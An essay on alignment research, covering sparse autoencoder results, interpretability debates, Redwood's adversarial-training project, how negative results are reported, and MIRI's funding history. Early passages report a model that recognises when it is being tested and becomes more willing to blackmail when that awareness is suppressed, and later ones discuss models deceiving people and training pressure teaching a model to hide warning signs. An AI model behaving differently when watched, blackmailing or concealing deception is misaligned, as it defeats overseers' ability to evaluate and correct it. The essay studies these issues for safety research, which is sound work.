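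The 8% figure needs care because steering could have made the model behave worse directly, if the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment. The DeepMind team did not think this had happened, but considered it important to check. The team also noted that the result depended on the vector, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail anyone. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that, even with its test awareness suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

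The case is also awkward for the pragmatic approach. Jack Lindsey, who led the work at Anthropic, prefers to explore a question freely and use a measurable task only as a final check. His team first asked what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. If they had optimized for a large change in misaligned behavior, they could not have trusted the result. The DeepMind team agreed, but thought Lindsey's group could reasonably explore more freely than most because it had unusually good judgment and early access to new models.

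### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. To detect harmful intent or make a model talk about a bridge, researchers have to know in advance which concept they want. They can then collect examples and train a probe, or ask the model. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because its reconstruction contains less information than the model's original activity. But researchers who want to find out which concepts predict how many people click on a headline can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, whereas an SAE can give them a long list of candidates.

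Researchers have used SAEs and related methods to find concepts that predict partisanship in speeches to Congress, and to show that a model plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. The DeepMind team calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

The distinction explains the existing results well, partly because Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. It is also harder to test, because when nobody knows the answer beforehand, it is less clear which simple method is the best one to compare SAEs against. The probing study gives some reason for caution, since it found that ordinary probes could reveal many of the same problems in datasets. The researchers still found these problems considerably more easily with SAEs, and they expected ordinary probes to miss some of the less prominent ones.

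There are also exceptions among tasks with known concepts. In one study that the DeepMind team cites, SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse than them when the data was only in English.

### New evidence in 2026

Because the true features of real models aren't known, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered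 43%.

Nearly all of the features the SAEs found were among the most common. This could be a serious problem for safety research if the concepts that matter most, such as a plan to deceive developers, are rare. But when all features were equally common, one type of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three out of 3,200. The data was also artificial, and may be harder or easier for SAEs to analyze than the activity of a real model.

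The same study compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions in which training could not freely adjust some of the parts. The researchers either fixed these parts at random values or kept them close to where they had started. These handicapped SAEs did almost as well on standard measures:

| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
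| How well people's language can describe the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise changes to what a model recalls | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these measures do not establish that an SAE has found a model's real features, but these results do not show that SAE features are random either. In one of the handicapped versions, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means identical. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction unrelated to the starting point, so this version had room to learn. The results weaken some of the earlier evidence for SAEs more than they strengthen the evidence against them.

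Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, present evidence that SAEs can steer models better than AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, had suggested. They suspected that the features' labels, which language models had written, were bad. They instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to the score that the original benchmark reported for LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of parameters. Prompting the model still worked better.

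The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site and took the LoRA score from the earlier study. Someone who needs to steer a model toward a particular concept may find no good feature for it. The simpler labels also improved prompting. Still, the large improvement suggests that some of the earlier losses came from how researchers labeled and used the features rather than from the features themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend using SAEs to steer deployed models, which they describe as a kind of "controlled damage". They think steering is more useful for checking that a feature matches its label.

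Some researchers have looked for other ways to read a model's activity. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, cites the limits of SAEs as a reason either to rethink how models represent concepts or to let people question models in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pursue the second option in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method turns a model's activity directly into text. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the text said that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". AI agents equipped with the method outperformed other approaches at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

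Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author of the probing study, is also the corresponding author of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*. He had moved on from SAEs in their earlier form but still aimed to discover what a model represents without choosing the concepts in advance. The paper says SAEs taught Anthropic's researchers a great deal but produced complicated results that only trained people could interpret. The new method produces readable text, but *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the method can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the model's activity led to a given explanation.

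Anthropic has not abandoned SAEs either. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the company's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the features its researchers used. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that used SAE features to search samples of the model's training transcripts for signs of deception and cheating. This is closer to the use Peng and colleagues recommend than to competing with linear probes, though the system did look for some concepts people had named in advance.

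### Can proxy tasks mislead?

The DeepMind team itself warned that researchers can optimize too hard for a proxy task. A lie detector might score very well on a test by detecting when a model writes "I should lie now", then miss a model that deceives people without saying so. The team recommends that researchers keep asking how the task could differ from the real goal, and change the task when it does.

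A commenter on the team's announcement doubted that problems with today's models are good stand-ins for problems with future ones. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first few words of its answer for it. This may work now because models don't check for it. Future models may detect it, so a method that wins a contest today could later stop working. The commenter preferred to build artificial test cases, for example by teaching a model about the trick first. A defender of the team's approach replied that such cases are good for testing one narrow prediction, but that people who explore them freely may discover only quirks of the artificial setup.

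*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues instead that interpretability research takes extra work, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to beat methods that avoid this work by ignoring a model's internals. Projects will then survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a real drawback if understanding takes many years to become useful. But the team allows tasks that test understanding, such as predicting how a small change to a prompt will affect a model's behavior. If a method can't help anyone make such predictions, there is little reason to think it has explained the model.

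### The case for more time

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compares practical methods to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead. A full understanding would be more like a debugger that lets the programmer see what is happening. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

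Gao agrees that research needs feedback but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of that part and measure how much worse the model gets. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. As an example of progress, he cites a 2022 study that explained one simple behavior using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

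The comparison is less impressive than it looks because Gao's team trained new models designed to be easier to understand, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models. His next milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, so he is not offering a method for today's largest models.

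A critic in the comments thought that full understanding was impossible, since a capable model contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The critic saw little reason to call Gao's approach ambitious if it aimed only for better explanations than practical methods provide. A supporter answered that practical methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a warning sign inside a model to decide how to train it, the training also rewards hiding that sign. The supporter thought a deeper understanding might remain reliable under this pressure, and that a research direction should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

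Richard Ngo objected to planning research around its expected impact at all. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the March 2025 test, replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, sided with Ngo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He wrote that spectacle makers had a practical use for lenses, but Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. A reader pointed out that Galileo was already trying to settle a major scientific question, and Bau added more about that question to the text. The revised example supports patient research on an important question better than it supports following every curiosity.

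None of these arguments depends much on how SAEs performed. Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Gao had worked on SAEs himself and remained hopeful about understanding networks by other means. The results mainly changed the minds of people who had expected SAEs to be useful soon and had agreed in advance on how to test that.

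## How are negative results recorded and shared?

Alignment researchers mostly record negative results in blog posts and informal notes. Outsiders can usually find out that a well-known program failed, but they can learn why only if someone who worked on it explains.

The explanation is very useful to people working on other methods. In the earlier worked example, a rival method's estimated chance of success was 22.4%. It fell to 8.5% if the researchers had found a shared obstacle and rose to 32.5% if they had not.

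| Where the failure appears | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2020 announcement | The aim of the work, and that its leaders had lost hope | The technical work and the cause of the failure |
| Google DeepMind's informal notes | Methods, numbers and the team's confidence in them | Anything the team chose not to write up |
| Redwood Research's second account of a 2022 project | What went wrong, and how the first account misled readers | Whether a better attempt would have worked |
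| David Matolcsi's posts about ARC | Obstacles, and ARC's replies to them | Parts of the plan that he never understood |
| Arb Research's yearly reviews | Which agendas are active, with links to some critiques | Usually, why anyone stopped |

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

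MIRI worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI, and thought it would be very difficult to tell in advance whether they would. It gave two older ideas as examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

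This worry also got in the way of the research. Staff noticed they were avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

MIRI also thought outsiders would get little from unfinished work. It compared its research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who needed hundreds of pages to describe what James Clerk Maxwell later put into a few equations. MIRI preferred to wait until it could state its results that concisely. This is reasonable for research that succeeds, but failed research never reaches that stage, so others could learn from it only by reading the unfinished work.

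MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, get feedback and help people elsewhere. It also noted that others might waste effort rediscovering findings it held back. But its list of drawbacks doesn't include the possibility that the research would fail and that others would repeat the same mistakes.

At the time, nobody involved expected the research to "die soon", but two years later MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. Outsiders know little about what happened in between. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and often thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic. Nobody could repeat the project or diagnose its failure from that. MIRI's publications from 2020 are a poor substitute, because MIRI warned that its public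 work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

Secrecy made successes hard to assess too. In the 2018 announcement, Soares mentioned he had solved the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained he wasn't spending much time on papers.

MIRI had a plausible reason to keep the technical details private even after the project failed. Some staff still hoped to rescue it, and a new general method of optimization might be useful to people building more powerful AI. But MIRI could probably have shared its evidence for and against each of the causes of failure that Soares thought possible without explaining how to build anything.

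### Results that don't make a paper

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been much more open about small failures. In 2024 it published a set of "snippets", short reports that it thought would interest other researchers but that didn't yet meet its standard for a paper. They included early results, attempts to repeat other people's work, and negative results. The team got the idea from the monthly updates by Anthropic's interpretability researchers.

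One snippet covers a common problem in training SAEs, where some features stop responding to anything. The usual remedy was to reset these dead features. Anthropic had suggested "ghost grads", an extra term in the training loss meant to revive them. When the DeepMind team tried this, it worked less well than resetting. Multiplying the extra term by the proportion of dead features made the two methods about equally good, but the team still saw no compelling reason to switch. Hardly anyone would write a paper about this result, but sharing it could save another group from running the same experiments.

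The team stated how confident it was in its results where it could, and expected to be wrong about at least some of them. It asked people to treat the snippets like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Reporting a failure takes little work under this lower standard, but readers have to check more for themselves.

The team also published its March 2025 results on SAEs as informal notes, and other researchers have taken them seriously. Korznikov and colleagues cite them at the start of their 2026 paper as one of two recent negative results on practical uses of SAEs.

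Formal venues also accept some negative results. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published Kantamneni and colleagues' study of SAE probes, which had largely negative findings. But a group that stops after one disappointing experiment will rarely have enough evidence for such a paper, so informal notes may be the only realistic place for its result.

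### Redwood's two accounts of one project

Redwood Research published two accounts of the same project about four months apart in 2022, and the second is much less favorable.

The project used adversarial training, or training a model on inputs that made it fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model had to add one sentence to a short story without anyone getting hurt. A second model, the classifier, rejected any proposed sentence that seemed to involve an injury. Redwood originally wanted a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell.

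The blog post accompanying the paper reported encouraging numbers. About 2.5% of the unfiltered examples involved an injury. With a strict classifier, the rate fell to about 0.003%, so finding one failure by checking random examples would require looking at about 30,000 of them, at a cost of around $10,000. Contractors using special tools, including one that suggested replacement words, could find a failure in 13 minutes for about $8. After Redwood trained the classifier on several thousand of their examples, the contractors needed 26 minutes. Redwood described the work as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

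Some of these comparisons made the project look better than it was. The rate fell from 2.5% to 0.003% before any adversarial training. After the training, the estimated rate was 0.002%, but the uncertainty was too large to show an improvement. The training did double the time an attacker with tools needed, but one reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and asked whether the project had "actually" worked.

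Another reader questioned the claim that finding failures took about 1,000 times less effort with the tools. Redwood had compared contractors deliberately looking for failures with someone checking examples at random. When Redwood ran a fair test, comparing contractors with and without the tools, the tools made them only about twice as fast, though its staff thought the advantage was larger for more blatant failures.

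In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood had fallen well short of its target. He said the tone of the first post had been too positive and that the group regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood also added a notice to the first post.

The new account included worse results. A member of the team had spent about 40 minutes using the tools to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of involving an injury, low enough to let it through. The classifier had also learned little from about 6,000 adversarial examples. About 79% of the tool-assisted examples in the training set involved injuries, but at an ordinary 50% threshold, the classifier labeled more than 99% of similar examples harmless.

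Redwood thought it understood some of the reasons. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before. It had retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the final tools, which let them repeat the same tricks. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

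The task was also a poor stand-in for misalignment. A classifier that fails to recognize that a scene involves an injury will let it through, however well it was trained toward the right goal. A bigger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't have taught anyone much about alignment.

Redwood concluded that a group shouldn't expect very high reliability while making lots of mistakes, and that the project gave little evidence about what a better attempt on an easier task would achieve. It didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails. This account is far more useful to people working on related methods than news of the failure alone, because it lets them see which of Redwood's choices they share.

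Both accounts are public, but one is easier to find. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, at the end of 2022. Someone who reads only its abstract won't learn that Redwood thought it had fallen well short of its goal.

### Why ARC's obstacles went unwritten

Researchers can also leave a problem undocumented without meaning to hide it. Soon after David Matolcsi joined ARC, he noticed that its staff had never written down many of the key questions they were working on. He volunteered to write a public description of the agenda and its obstacles, and ARC was very supportive.

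But whenever he tried, he couldn't present the plan in a way that sounded right to Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. After he left, he stopped waiting because he expected his understanding to get worse as his memories faded and the agenda changed.

Matolcsi thinks ARC communicated so little in large part because he had volunteered for a job and then didn't do it. The delay also limited the discussion that followed. When ARC had fuller answers in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer "in the loop enough" to respond constructively.

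He eventually published with a warning that he had probably misrepresented some of his colleagues' views. ARC could then correct him in public, as it could have if he had published a year earlier.

### What the shallow reviews record

Yearly reviews are meant to cover the whole field. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) belongs to an older series that compared organizations, partly to help people decide where to donate. The "shallow reviews", which started in 2023, list research agendas instead. A typical entry briefly describes the agenda, explains how it is supposed to help, names some of the people involved, lists recent publications, and links to critiques.

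In the 2023 edition, the reviewers complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The active agendas had changed completely since one reviewer entered the field five years earlier.

The reviewers could find out little about some of the programs in that edition. They wrote that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened" at Ought, known for researching how to split up hard questions, and that the details were unclear. They called recursive reward modeling, a relative of iterated amplification, "supposedly not dead". They found nothing public from that year on ARC's theoretical work. One of the few clear records of a program ending was a postmortem by a small group that had set out to study the sharp left turn.

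Arb Research's reviews of technical AI safety have grown from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025, and it now says it also tracks "things which didn't pan out". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) does this much better in some entries than in others.

The entry on SAEs is one of the better ones. It links to five critiques, so a newcomer would quickly learn that there was a problem. The critiques include Google DeepMind's negative results and a post arguing that the SAE bubble had popped but the method was still promising.

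The entry on heuristic explanations lists only Matolcsi's name under critiques and doesn't summarize his objections. It also lists his posts as one of the agenda's five outputs for the year. Anyone who judged how well the agenda was doing by its number of outputs would therefore count a former employee's doubts in its favor.

The record on debate has become worse in one respect. The reviewers' 2023 entry on a group that studied debate linked to the obfuscated arguments problem and to disappointing experiments, which they labeled "it doesn't work right now (2022)". The only critique in the 2025 entry on debate is a different post from 2022. The entry also includes the prover-estimator protocol, which addresses obfuscation, but readers have to open that paper to learn about the problem.

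The agent foundations entry lists no critiques. It also doesn't mention that MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024, a few months before the period the review covers.

The Graveyard of inactive agendas has only two items, half of FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) and the "science of evals" (research on how to test AI models properly). The reviewers give no reason for either. They separate these from three organizations that had published nothing that year but were otherwise active, so they don't treat a lack of publications as proof that work has stopped.

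The reviews are therefore useful for finding failures that others have already explained, but they rarely explain failures themselves. The reviewers say they probably missed many critiques, and that technical critiques are "somewhat rare". For most of the agendas that seemed inactive or had published nothing, they asked the people involved whether the reviews had missed any work. Those people know the most about the agendas, but they may be reluctant to say their own project is dead.

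The reviewers could help a lot by carrying old critiques over from one edition to the next and asking the people behind each inactive agenda for a sentence or two on when and why they stopped.

### How many failures go unreported?

Publication bias occurs when researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 60 groups try a method and it works for 10 of them. If all 10 successful groups publish their results but only 10 of the other 50 do, readers will think the method works half the time, when it actually works one time in six.

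Machine-learning researchers have set up venues for negative results. Since 2020, a series of workshops called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has invited papers about ideas that should have worked but didn't. However, a workshop paper usually does less for a researcher's career than a main-conference paper, so many researchers still have more incentive to start a new project than to write up a failed one.

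The size of the bias in alignment research is hard to estimate because nobody can count the failures that researchers never wrote up. The titles in the 2025 shallow review give a rough idea of what they do write up. Of the 44 outputs it lists for SAEs and related methods, only about five have titles that question or criticize SAEs. This doesn't prove that anyone was hiding failures, since a critical paper can have a neutral title and most of the projects may have succeeded. But a newcomer who skimmed the list would be unlikely to guess that one of the leading teams had just moved away from SAEs.

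Interpretability may be more open about its problems than other areas of AI. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a song mocking some of the field's methods, includes the opinion that interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing" about their methods and minor setbacks than anyone else in AI. The songwriter thinks other areas should be more introspective too, and denies that interpretability is in worse shape than those areas.

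This is only one person's impression, but it suggests caution when comparing programs. SAEs have a long public record of failure partly because many people tested them and reported what they found. A method with no such record may be better, or its supporters may have tested it less or not reported the results.

### Reasons to keep a failure private

The simplest reason negative results go unpublished is that writing takes time, which researchers would often rather spend on something that might work. That is a good reason not to turn every failed experiment into a paper, but a weaker one for publishing nothing about a project that took years, since a useful account can be short. Redwood's second post takes about eight minutes to read and covers what the group hoped for, what it found and what it would do differently.

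Researchers may also fear for their reputation. At least some readers responded well to Redwood's admission. One later wrote that it had made them hopeful about the quality of discussion in the field, and that Redwood didn't seem to have made a similar mistake since. But this case may not be typical, because groups that expect a hostile reaction are less likely to publish.

The best reason for secrecy is the danger that publishing some results would help people build more powerful AI. That could justify withholding the design of a new optimization method, but hardly the finding that a classifier missed a description of someone's death. MIRI thought the danger mattered less if advanced AI was close, because its ideas would then have little time to influence how others built it. MIRI's leaders now expect advanced AI sooner than they did then, so by their own reasoning, the case for releasing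 details of the 2017 program has probably grown stronger.

A published failure could also lead researchers to abandon a good idea too early. Ghost grads would have looked not worth pursuing if the DeepMind team had stopped after its first test, and a reader who knew only that Redwood's classifier had failed might have given up on adversarial training. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting how much effort they put in, which versions they tried and what they still think might work.

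Vague reports can do similar damage. A few more details in MIRI's 2020 announcement might have kept readers from thinking that the institute was giving up on agent foundations.

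## Do funders respond to failure?

MIRI's funders did not respond much to its failures. Open Philanthropy increased its support while still doubting the research, and the largest donation to MIRI came five months after MIRI announced that its main program had largely failed. But most of this money was for general support, and donors often had reasons to back MIRI that didn't depend on its mathematics. MIRI is the best case here because its grants and its assessments of its own work are both public.

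### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Outsiders found MIRI's research hard to judge, so Open Philanthropy arranged an unusually thorough review. MIRI picked five of its best recent results in agent foundations. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics reviewed the four that had been written up. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then spent a day comparing impressions.

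They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. They compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a useful warning, because ten years later developers build the most capable AI with deep learning.

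Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It still made a grant because it thought it might have misjudged the research, and because it valued having people in the field who looked for ways that standard methods could go wrong. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

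MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence about its progress, like the failure of the tiny project in the earlier worked example. But a funder would then need another way to tell whether MIRI was making progress, and Open Philanthropy found no compelling method to add to the conversations it was already having.

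### Dewey's estimate and the 2017 renewal

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the main part of agent foundations. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of how an AI system should reason were unsatisfying, and that developers who don't understand what their system is doing should be very worried. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought the work would have won over more AI researchers if it were very promising.

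If little other alignment research took place, he thought a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI. He then cut the figure to about 10%, because he expected that training AI to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of would make the theory unnecessary. He took the idea for this training largely from Christiano.

Dewey's estimate for MIRI therefore depended on the progress of a rival approach, learning from people. He wrote that serious problems with that approach would make him more pessimistic about alignment research in general but more optimistic that MIRI's work would help. By his figures, its complete failure could have moved his estimate from 10% back toward 20%. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described at the end of 2020 were a problem of this kind. Open Philanthropy had settled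 that year's grant to MIRI by then, so we can't tell from that grant whether it would have followed Dewey's reasoning.

Dewey thought a 10% chance justified some funding, since few others would pay for the work. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the research was more important than it looked, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy nonetheless raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Logical induction, the work MIRI is now best known for, had been the fifth result in the 2016 review. The outside academics did not see it then, because MIRI had not written it up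 and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation.

Giving so much weight to one review is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose a qualified reviewer would be enthusiastic about valuable research 10% of the time and about worthless research 2% of the time. One enthusiastic review is then five times as likely if the research is valuable as if it is worthless, while one unenthusiastic review is only weak evidence that it is worthless. If nine other reviewers were unenthusiastic, the ratio falls from 5 to about 2.3. The earlier reviewers had read different papers, so the true weight is probably between these figures.

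Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Neither reason concerned the conditions it had set in 2016, when it said that after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The machine-learning work had since lost people. In July, MIRI (2017) reported that Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and that its priorities had shifted somewhat. Taylor was the only researcher there whom Open Philanthropy had credited with much hands-on experience of machine learning.

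### How the 2020 grant grew so large

| Award date | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Strong doubts about the research, but possible misjudgment, a distinctive viewpoint and past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review of logical induction; less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
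| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same |

These grants total about $14.6 million. For the last two, Open Philanthropy used an experimental committee of staff and outside advisers and did not publish a new assessment of the research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, after reading material from several organizations and discussing each one, every member proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals.

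Averaging gives an enthusiastic minority influence. If three of five members would give an organization nothing, one would give $5 million and one $10 million, the average is $3 million, whereas a majority vote would give nothing. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment, which suits a funder that hopes for occasional big successes. But it also allows a grant to continue after most of the people deciding on it have lost confidence. Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened to MIRI.

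Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't understand these grantees well enough to provide the oversight it wanted, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. MIRI's secrecy could only have made both problems worse.

Most of the increase reflects MIRI's growth. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI (2020) expected the new money to cover roughly 60%. The share rose only slightly, but MIRI's yearly budget had grown from about $2 million in 2016 to more than $7 million. A funder who pays a steady share of a growing organization's costs will give more each year regardless of the research results.

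MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, the year it announced that its 2017 program had largely failed. This figure is half the sum of the new grant and the last $1.06 million of the 2019 grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* dates the award to February, and MIRI made its announcement in December, so the grant was not a response to the failure. But the committee could have known that progress was disappointing, because MIRI had said so publicly two months before the award.

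### What donors did after the announcement

In its December 2020 announcement, MIRI also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had just awarded it another $563,000 for research. SFF organizes grant decisions mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and wanted to wait until its plans were firmer before making its case to donors.

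MIRI received much larger gifts in May 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. The investor had given $1.01 million in 2017, MIRI's largest donation at that time. Cryptocurrency prices were very high in early 2021, and MIRI has since said it tends to receive substantial support from cryptocurrency donors during booms. The timing of its largest donation may therefore reflect cryptocurrency prices more than anyone's opinion of its research.

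After the failure, MIRI itself chose to cut its yearly spending, which fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. A funder that gives general support leaves this kind of decision to the grantee. This worked reasonably well here because MIRI was willing to admit that its program had failed and had enough money to stop without collapsing. A group that depends on its next project grant has much less freedom to do the same.

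At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded its research would also fund its new work on policy and public communication. A year later, its first fundraiser in six years brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 155 of the donors had given before, and they provided 62% of the donations. The total was well short of the $6 million goal, but then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, gave $10 million. These two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

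Many donors thus seem to have been loyal to the organization or its cause rather than to a particular research program. But some may be funding MIRI's campaign to halt AI development because the research failed. MIRI argues for a halt partly because it concluded that alignment research, including its own, has gone far too slowly, and these donors may accept that argument.

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which of its projects had failed, which of those had still been justified, and what they had cost. A MIRI employee replied that smaller and clearer projects had succeeded more often, but could not offer a comparison that would help an outsider evaluate future projects. The employee said MIRI looks for donors who will accept many unsuccessful experiments for an occasional large success, and that people who want to buy a known product should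 give MIRI less.

### What happened to the agent foundations researchers

The researchers who left MIRI in June 2024 had a harder time. When Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he had been out of work for more than a month and had no grant. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision process that ended the team, and later on applications. He opened a Patreon account to collect monthly donations, partly because he preferred being supported by people who valued his work to regularly justifying it to grantmakers. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to earn a salary. Others told him to add higher tiers, and someone soon signed up for one at $500.

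Several former MIRI researchers also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) through a new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). In 2025 SFF recommended $165,000 for the group's technical research and $79,000 for work on algorithm design. The assessors disagreed about the technical research. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows $97,000 for it from the freedom track, $43,000 from the main track, and nothing from the fairness track.

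More money came in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these recommendations for agent foundations and closely related theory:

| Recipient | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, a research group | $19,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,019,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 | $500,000 |
| James Payor's work on foundations for formal verification | $9,000 | $198,000 | $207,000 |
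| AFFINE's technical research | $37,000 | $166,000 | $203,000 |

The total is about $1.9 million, or 3% of the $63.64 million that SFF expected to distribute in its main round. Moskovitz provided 93% of it. He was also one of the main funders of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, so agent foundations still depends heavily on a donor who was supporting it in 2016.

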